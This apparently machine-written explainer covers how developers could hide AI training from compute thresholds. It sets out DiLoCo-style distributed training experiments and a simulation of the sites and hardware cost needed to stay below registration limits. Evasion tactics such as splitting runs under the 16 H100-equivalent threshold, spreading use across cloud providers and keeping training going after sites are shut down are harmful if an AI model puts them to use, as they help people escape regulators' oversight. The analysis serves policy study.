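# The trade-off between stealth and training efficiency in evading AI compute oversight

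## Compute rules and the choices open to an evader

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, used to build it. A large AI model acquires its abilities during training, when specialized chips adjust billions of numerical parameters over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. More compute generally makes a model more capable, so several laws and treaty proposals use the amount of training compute to decide which models to oversee. These rules work only to the extent that authorities know the training is happening. A developer who wants to avoid a rule can try to hide the training, but doing so costs money, takes time or makes the model worse.

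Lawmakers had practical reasons for choosing compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that every model needs compute to train, that a developer can estimate the amount before training, and that an outsider can verify it afterwards. Large amounts also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. The article treats the threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer review, because compute is only a rough guide to danger.

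*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, says that such thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. An evader is a developer, company or state that hides training that a rule covers. It tries to train the model without a large, monitored cluster. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, tries to find the hidden training.

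### Why developers train in one place

Training consists of a very large number of small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate a small improvement to the model and share it with one another before continuing. Chips in a large run do this several times a second, as Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Every connection adds a delay, and over long distances the time light takes to travel through glass fiber also matters. The capacity of the connections matters more than these delays. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the standard link inside a modern data center at 400 gigabits per second or more, at least 4,000 times the 100 megabits per second of a modest household connection.

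A single location also makes repairs easier. Meta counted 419 hardware failures in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips. Rahman notes that a concentrated cluster lets one team look after all the machines. Chips that share memory recover from failures better, so the developer can save backup copies of the partly trained model less often.

Limited electricity supply, however, gives developers a reason to split training runs across data centers. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. OpenAI linked several data centers to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Because splitting a run is ordinary commercial practice, it is not in itself a sign of evasion. It also conceals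 little when each data center is huge.

Huge data centers are hard to hide. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a nonprofit with no inspection powers, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the site has 824 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. It based these figures on satellite and drone images, visible cooling equipment, company statements and regulatory filings. A government could also use electricity records and chip sales. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even counting several locations together.

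However, public information drops off quickly below the largest systems. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled details of about 500 large systems from public sources and estimated that these made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Their list included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. An evader has a better chance of staying hidden with a small or mid-sized system than with one the size of Abilene.

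### What the thresholds measure

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total FLOP for a run to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. A standard approximation is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the total FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

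There is no agreed standard for what counts toward a model's total training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU AI Act requires developers to also count later fine-tuning on narrower data and the compute used to generate artificial training data. Whether a rule applies to a model near the threshold can therefore depend on which method is used.

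Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The unit doesn't account for memory, which limits how large a model a small group of chips can train. By Rahman's figures, 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips come to just under 16 H100-equivalents. Those 50 chips have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, while 16 H100s have 1,280.

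A training threshold is the total FLOP above which a rule applies to a model. A registration threshold is the size above which an owner must declare a cluster, whatever its chips are used for. An evader can avoid registration by dividing a training run among clusters that are each below the registration threshold. This doesn't reduce the run's total FLOP, so the developer must still meet any requirements that apply above the training threshold.

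The main compute rules come from two enacted laws, a lapsed American order and a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. Rahman also works there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the source for the order's rule on clusters.

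| Rule | Status | Training threshold | Consequence above it | Registration threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; no false statements about catastrophic risk | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report the run, cybersecurity and risk management to the government | 10^20 operations per second with links of 100 gigabits per second |
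| Treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues | Proposed in 2025 | 10^22 FLOP; 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10^22; ban above 10^24 (10^23 for fine-tuning) | 16 H100-equivalents |

The proposed treaty is far stricter than anything in force. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, a level that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, exceed by a factor of four or five. Scher and colleagues justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear. No one inside the coalition could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The American order's threshold for clusters was some 6,000 times higher, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

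The existing rules also rely on self-reporting by developers. Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain all depended on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting runs that a company had left out.

### Frontier scale in 2026

The thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the largest current training runs, and only outside estimates of those exist. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but warns that this number rests on vague company statements. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov assumes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably a model of that size.

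A discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* includes the arithmetic behind such a number. About 300 megawatts of the capacity available to a leading company in late 2025 would power about 200,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second at full speed. Three months at 40 percent of full speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This matches Nesov's number, but probably because both rest on the same reasoning, so it should not count as independent evidence. Still, the inputs are plausible, and an error of a factor of two would change little in what follows. As late as autumn 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

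Frontier scale in 2026 is thus about 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times the Californian threshold, a hundred times the European one and a thousand times the level at which the proposed treaty would ban training. The gap keeps widening because training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An evader therefore needs much less compute to break a rule in secret than to keep up with the frontier in secret.

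A single site of 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed, would need roughly two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 2,500 years to reach 10^27. To finish the larger run in two years, an evader would need about 1,250 such sites, even if splitting the work between them wasted nothing. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate and could finish the same run in about ten days if its owner used the whole site for it.

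### The evader's choices

An evader can alter five things about a run, alone or together:

- Spreading the run over more sites (separately housed groups of chips) keeps the power draw and the footprint of each one small. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run yields less effective compute, meaning the compute that a single well-connected cluster would need for the same progress.
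- Making each site smaller can bring it under a registration threshold and out of reach of thermal and electrical monitoring, but a small site has little memory and may force the evader to train a model too small for the amount of training it receives.
- Synchronizing less often hides the run's network traffic among ordinary internet use. The price is some loss of training progress, because each site works for longer on an outdated copy.
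- Training for longer lets the evader reach the same total with fewer chips and fewer sites, while giving informants and inspectors more time and rivals a chance to overtake the model with newer hardware.
- Buying chips outside recorded channels keeps the purchase from anyone who tracks sales, at an acquisition premium over the open-market price and with sellers and middlemen who know about the deal.

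These choices interact, often to the evader's disadvantage. A dispersed run is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which is why Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against it. Shortening the run leaves less time for discovery but requires more hardware and more sites at once. Each additional site adds people, premises, purchases and contracts that can expose the run.

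An evader can rent computing power instead of buying chips. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a customer splits one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a suspicious amount of use. Training methods that need less communication between sites make this easier, and the cloud companies would have to share customer information to notice it.

### Escaping a report, a licence or a ban

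How much an evader has to hide depends on the kind of rule. The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the former US executive order are reporting rules. They let a developer train a model of any size but require it to disclose the model, test it or publish safety plans. To avoid these requirements, a developer has to hide how much compute it used. The simplest way is to train in an ordinary data center and understate the figure. Since the authorities rely on the company's own figure, spreading the chips across sites would add protection only if someone came to check.

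A licensing rule requires developers to get approval before training begins. The treaty proposal applies such a rule to its middle band, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and also requires monitoring. An evader must therefore start concealing the run before its first step, and gains an earlier start, or freedom from the licence's conditions and the risk of refusal.

When a training run is prohibited, no paperwork can make it legal. The evader must hide the training and also be careful with the finished model, since selling it openly would invite questions about its origin. If the evader succeeds, it has a model that law-abiding competitors cannot have. A government might spend a great deal of money for that advantage, but a company that only wants to avoid paperwork would not.

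All of these cases fit one comparison. Evasion pays when

*E* + *pF* < *C* + *V*

where *E* is the extra cost of training in hidden form, including any acquisition premium and loss of quality, *p* is the probability of discovery, *F* is the punishment, *C* is the cost of complying and *V* is what the forbidden activity is worth to the evader. Under a reporting regime *V* is close to zero, because the developer may train the model anyway, and evasion has to pay for itself out of saved compliance costs. Under a ban *V* can exceed everything else in the comparison.

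In Rahman's simulation, reaching 10^26 FLOP with small unregistered sites takes $3.8 billion of hardware, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million. No company would scatter that much hardware to avoid such a small fine, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might consider $3.8 billion cheap.

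## Training experiments on infrequent synchronization

Synchronizing less often is one of the evader's five choices, and companies have tested it for commercial reasons. They want to train across data centers with modest links between them and to keep a broken machine in one building from stopping work in the others. Their published experiments are the best evidence of how dispersing training affects a model.

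### How the method works

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. Each group uses its share of the batch to calculate a gradient, which has one number per parameter giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. This requires every group to send and receive one number per parameter at every step.

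A team at Google DeepMind relaxed this requirement. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method whose name is short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data. *H* is the synchronization interval.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends only the difference, which is the net change from all *H* steps.
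4. An "outer" optimizer averages the differences from all sites and uses the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins the next round.

With *M* sites, the average in the fourth step is Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ_old − θ_*m*), where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_*m* is site *m*'s copy at the end. The outer optimizer combines this average with momentum, a running record of earlier rounds' averages, so the shared model moves further in directions that stay consistent across rounds. Plain averaging performed poorly in the team's tests.

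Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and a site sends each number in 16 bits. One exchange then comes to 20 gigabytes. For a run of 100,000 steps over a link of 1 gigabit per second, each site's outgoing traffic would be:

| *H* | Exchanges | Data sent per site | Time spent sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2,000 terabytes | 185 days |
| 30 | 3,333 | 67 terabytes | 6 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 terabytes | 2 days |
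| 500 | 200 | 4 terabytes | 9 hours |

The total falls in proportion to *H*, but each exchange is still a burst of 20 gigabytes.

### The first experiments

The original models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then continued for 64,000 steps with eight copies and *H* = 500. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training that used the same compute and 500 times the traffic.

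DiLoCo beat one way of using many chips at once, but it was not the most efficient use of the compute. In the same experiment, a stronger baseline used the same compute for eight times as many consecutive small steps and reached a lower perplexity of 14.72, though training took eight times as long.

Two further tests help show how far an evader could take the method. Raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding copies brought little benefit. Each copy ran for a fixed number of steps, so 64 copies used eight times as much compute as eight copies, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

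Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to reduce the traffic further. Sites exchange a few layers of the model at a time to avoid large bursts, keep training during exchanges, and round each number they send to 4 bits. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens in two copies with *H* = 100. It matched ordinary training on loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the logarithm of perplexity, while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They estimated that training over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 for the ordinary method.

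Not all of these changes work on their own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with exchanges running in the background but without dividing the model into parts. Training broke down after about 900 steps at *H* = 100, and about 500 steps with the settings that the Streaming DiLoCo team recommended. Restarting a failed run uses extra chip time for any developer, and for an evader it also raises the risk of discovery.

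### How the penalty changes with size and number of copies

The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight copies, and tuned the settings for each combination. They then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. *H* was 30 throughout, and every model received about 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, so a positive number means a higher loss.

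| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of copies at every model size. It shrinks as models get larger, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Above that size there is less evidence, and with four copies the penalty stopped falling. The curves Charles and colleagues had fitted to the smaller models imply that it should have disappeared before 10 billion parameters. Imperfect settings could explain this discrepancy, since the team did not tune the two largest models individually, but it is still a reason not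 to assume that the penalty vanishes at frontier scale.

In the single-copy column, the advantage over ordinary training comes entirely from the outer optimizer, because a single copy has no others to exchange updates with. A law-abiding developer with one large cluster can use that optimizer too. An evader with eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model has a loss 1.5 percent higher than that developer's, and 1.1 percent higher than with ordinary training.

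Offsetting even these small increases in loss takes substantial compute. In the curve fitted to ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to *N*^−0.095, where *N* is the number of parameters. Training data grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of *N*. Making up a deficit of 1.1 percent therefore takes a model about 12 percent larger and about 25 percent more compute, while making up 1.5 percent takes about 35 percent more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on the same experiments and estimates that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one. By these estimates, eight sites yield between two-thirds and four-fifths as much effective compute as their chips would in one cluster. Applying the trend to thousands of sites would mean extrapolating far beyond the range that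 Charles and colleagues tested.

Researchers have proposed explanations for both trends but have not proven them. Between exchanges, each copy adapts to its own data. When the outer optimizer averages the changes, the conflicting parts cancel out, and the training that produced them is wasted. With more copies, more of the changes conflict, and each copy's changes are based on a smaller share of a fixed amount of data. Larger models seem to suffer less because their copies interfere less when averaged, as Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023.

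Larger models also have an advantage in bandwidth. As a model grows, the calculation in each step grows faster than the amount of data to exchange, which leaves more time to send it. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations of Streaming DiLoCo, models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95 percent of the time. Charles and colleagues estimated that without background exchanges, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would need 34 gigabits per second at *H* = 100 and 13 at *H* = 300 to keep chips equally busy, compared with 324 for ordinary training.

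### Uneven hardware and lost sites

All of these methods required every site to finish its round before any could continue. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later by copying the current model from another site. In simulations of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight decoupled groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for an ordinary run that could continue on fewer chips after failures. The team built this to handle hardware faults, but the same design would let a hidden run continue after the authorities closed one of its sites.

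In the team's tests, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens in eight copies averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary training. Results were similarly close for models of up to 9 billion parameters. These results are consistent with the penalty that Charles and colleagues measured, because benchmark averages vary by several tenths of a point from run to run, which could easily hide a 25 percent loss in effective compute.

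Mixing chips of different speeds worked only with careful coordination. On a cluster with two generations of Google's chips, when the central program accepted updates as soon as one site was ready, the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short waiting period recovered almost all of the loss. An evader who has to use whatever chips it can get would face this problem.

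Google has also tried the method between distant data centers, all of which it owned. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed.

### Damage that appears after pre-training

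A model with good loss can still turn out badly if it responds poorly to the later stages of training, in which developers teach it to hold conversations and solve problems. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found this in a model of about 550 million parameters, which they trained with eight copies and *H* = 100 using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot.

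After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for the ordinary model. The gap was much wider after fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, the ordinary model scored 33 percent and the DiLoCo model scored 25 percent, the same as guessing. Acker and colleagues then ran the later training stages of the pre-trained DiLoCo model with ordinary synchronization, but this did not help. They concluded that infrequent synchronization had irreversibly damaged the model's internal representations.

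If that were generally true, an evader could not repair a dispersed run by finishing it in a single cluster. But the experiment does not establish this, because the study did not examine the representations directly and its pre-training had gone unusually badly. Acker and colleagues reported a gap in loss of 0.15 to 0.20 and considered this in line with earlier work, but Charles and colleagues had measured 0.045 for a model of the same size with the same number of copies. The numbers are not strictly comparable, since the two teams used different data and *H* was larger in the nanochat study. Even so, a gap three or four times as wide suggests that the nanochat study used poor settings.

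The Decoupled DiLoCo team responded to the study by putting its own 5-billion-parameter models through the same fine-tuning. The DiLoCo model did worse on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4 percent), much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8 percent) and about the same on programming. Scores this scattered are weak evidence about small differences, but they rule out a general collapse. The team thinks fine-tuning cannot close a gap left by pre-training, a view that also fits the nanochat results.

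Neither experiment included the long reinforcement learning stage that developers now use to train reasoning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. This stage may suit dispersed sites better than pre-training, because sites can generate attempts with a copy of the model that is several steps out of date. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way with more than 800 machines contributing. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

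### The largest run over the internet

The experiments described so far mostly ran inside Google or on a single machine. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that strangers trained together over the public internet. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the approximation *C* = 6*ND*. An average of 16.9 sites contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s have roughly the capacity of 18 H100s, so even the smallest site would slightly exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues.

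The run combined *H* = 30 with heavy compression. Each site sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Discarding the other numbers would harm the model, as Streaming DiLoCo had found in tests that set values to zero. Covenant's sites instead kept what they had not sent and added it to the next round's changes.

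Each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet, computed for 82 percent of the time, even though it synchronized less than a third as often.

However, the reported link speeds do not fit these times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each site's compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and each site had to download the updates of up to 19 others. At 500 megabits per second, that would take about ten minutes and reduce the share of time spent computing to two-thirds. The reported 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the run is weak evidence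 that a model of this size can train efficiently over household connections.

The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6 percent against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. After fine-tuning it followed instructions well, which is further evidence that infrequent synchronization does no permanent damage. These results don't show how much dispersal reduced performance, because the two models learned from different data, and better data may have made up for losses in synchronization. Measuring the reduction would have required training the same model again in one cluster.

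Covenant-72B was also a very public project. The organizers coordinated the run through a public blockchain, from which they later counted the participants, and paid anyone who contributed useful work. Sites exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service, at addresses that all participants could see. When too few people joined, the organizers extended the training schedule. An evader would have to replace all these arrangements with private ones, and no published experiment has measured how that would affect training efficiency.

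Model size is also limited, because every site in a DiLoCo run has to hold the whole model. With the usual optimizer and 32-bit numbers, this takes 12 bytes per parameter, so the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s could hold at most about 107 billion parameters, with no room left for the calculations. Some groups avoid this limit by splitting the model among sites. The largest such model that Epoch AI found had 8 billion parameters.

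### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest model trained over the internet. Its training used almost 50 times the compute at which the proposed treaty would begin to require approval, and about half the amount at which it would ban training. This shows that dispersed training is possible at a scale the treaty would regulate. But the run reached only a twentieth of the European threshold and one two-hundredth of the Californian one, and frontier runs, at about 10^27 FLOP, are some 2,000 times larger.

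Even academic projects with a proper cluster now train with more compute than Covenant-72B used. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an open model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both rates continued, a 2,000-fold gap would close in about five and a half years. Growth seems to have been slower in 2026. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter internet run from 2025. A twentyfold increase would have required a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the year.

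Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, with some loss of quality. It doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips this decade, and it sees this as a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. It used two precedents to estimate how large such a network could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining machines are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

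Both networks grew that large by inviting everyone to join. An evader cannot advertise for participants, so it would have to buy or rent the chips itself.

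## Simulated costs of splitting a training run into small sites

An evader that buys its own chips needs to know how many sites a hidden run would take and how much the hardware would cost. Nobody has published an experiment at that scale, so the best available answer comes from a simulation. Rahman built it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the results in May 2026. The simulator extrapolates the losses measured in small training experiments to larger models and more sites, and Rahman used it to look for the cheapest hardware that would reach a given amount of compute.

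Rahman made the conditions hard for the evader. Each site stays within 16 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold in the treaty proposal. Sites exchange updates over consumer internet connections with a speed of 100 megabits per second and a 100-millisecond delay. The run can last at most 740 days, after which newer hardware and methods would overtake it. The simulation covers only pre-training, because it needs the most computation and communication, and Rahman expects an evader who manages it to find fine-tuning relatively easy.

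### How the model counts losses

Many of the operations in a dispersed run contribute little to the finished model. Rahman accounts for this in two steps:

effective compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × χ

The efficiency factor η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that covers the losses from training at many sites over slow links. The factor χ (chi) is a further penalty for training a model of the wrong size. The efficiency factor is itself a product of four parts:

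η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first part, η_H, is the penalty for infrequent synchronization. Rahman sets it at 1 − α log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the synchronization interval and α is a coefficient that shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so an interval of 50 steps gives an η_H of about 0.91. The simulated runs lose between 2 and 10 percent of their compute to this penalty.

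Compression reduces training efficiency less. Rahman assumes that sites shrink their updates 150-fold, about as much as the participants in Covenant-72B did, and sets η_comp at 0.99.

Divergence between copies, η_rep, causes most of the efficiency loss in most runs, with values from 0.90 down to 0.15. The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model, as in the experiments by Charles and colleagues.

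The last part, η_act, is 1 when every site holds the whole model, so it matters only when a model is too big for one site. Several sites can then hold a few layers each and pass their intermediate results, called activations, to one another over the internet. This is called pipeline parallelism. Activations are bulky, so sites have to compress them, and each handover adds some error. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, η_act is about 0.56 for a model spread over eight sites.

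The size penalty χ exists because a training run has a best balance between parameters and data. DeepMind researchers measured that balance in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives the usual formula for loss, which in slightly different notation is

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments, including *L*₀, the error that no amount of training removes. More parameters reduce only the second term, and more data reduces only the third. A small site has too little memory for a large *N*, so an evader with compute to spare can only add data, and the second term does not shrink. The resulting model is overtrained, meaning it was trained on more data than is efficient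 for its size. A developer with a single cluster could reach the same loss with less compute by training a larger model on less data, and χ measures how much less.

Some overtraining is normal. Commercial developers deliberately train smaller models past the Chinchilla balance because those models are cheaper to run. Rahman acknowledges that χ penalizes slight overtraining too heavily.

Multiplying η by χ also assumes that the two kinds of efficiency loss do not make each other worse. Charles and colleagues provide some support for this. They overtrained models of 335 million to 2.4 billion parameters in one, two and four copies, and loss fell with added compute in essentially the same way as without overtraining. Rahman's larger runs, however, have hundreds or thousands of copies, far more than Charles and colleagues tested.

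### Sites and hardware for each target

Rahman chose targets that match legal thresholds or well-known models. The table adds a column to the published results for the number of operations each run performs, which is its effective compute divided by η.

| Target (effective compute, FLOP) | Sites | Operations performed | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
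| 10^24 (treaty proposal's ban) | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4, estimated) | 101 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
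| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The simulated evader needs only two small sites to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's designers, Scher and colleagues, had already calculated that a single site of 16 H100s, running at half its full speed, would reach that limit in two years. They considered this "somewhat impractical" and accepted it. The simulated evader needs a second site mainly because Rahman's figures imply a lower speed, about 40 percent of the maximum.

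Returns diminish steeply after the first few sites. Going from 7 sites to 4,706 multiplies the hardware cost by 600 and quality-adjusted compute by about 6.5. The quality-adjusted compute of the most expensive run in the table equals Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and is about a fiftieth of what a frontier run uses in 2026. A developer today would get a better model than GPT-4 from the same compute because training methods have improved.

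Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as current frontier models. The table doesn't support this, because the run that matches GPT-5's estimated compute before the size penalty has less than a third of that compute once the penalty is applied.

Breaking a rule set at 10^26 FLOP can cost less than $3.8 billion, because legal thresholds apply to all the operations a developer performs, including wasteful ones. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, defines FLOP by total operations. On that basis, the 625-site run, at 2.5 × 10^26, is well past the Californian threshold. About 124 sites with $100 million of hardware could perform 10^26 operations in 740 days, though the model would be much worse than that many operations would usually produce.

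Evading existing law also wouldn't require such small sites. Rahman applied the treaty proposal's registration threshold to every target, but neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has one. A company hiding from Californian regulators could use a few ordinary data centers. The costs in the lower half of the table therefore apply only if someone enforces a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and in that case the training limit would probably be 10^24.

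### The cost of matching a single cluster

The useful comparison for an evader is with a developer who openly trains an equally good model. Rahman reports that a dispersed 10^25 run is about three times as expensive as one at a single site. That figure leaves out the size penalty, so the runs it compares have equal effective compute but produce models of unequal quality. The published results include enough information to correct for this.

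The two sites in the first row perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 8.1 × 10^23 each. Each site could perform 2.0 × 10^24 operations in 740 days at full speed, so it runs at 40 percent of that speed. The hardware for each site costs about $0.81 million, made up of 16 chips at $25,000 each and roughly as much again for servers and networking. A million dollars of hardware therefore buys about 10^24 operations.

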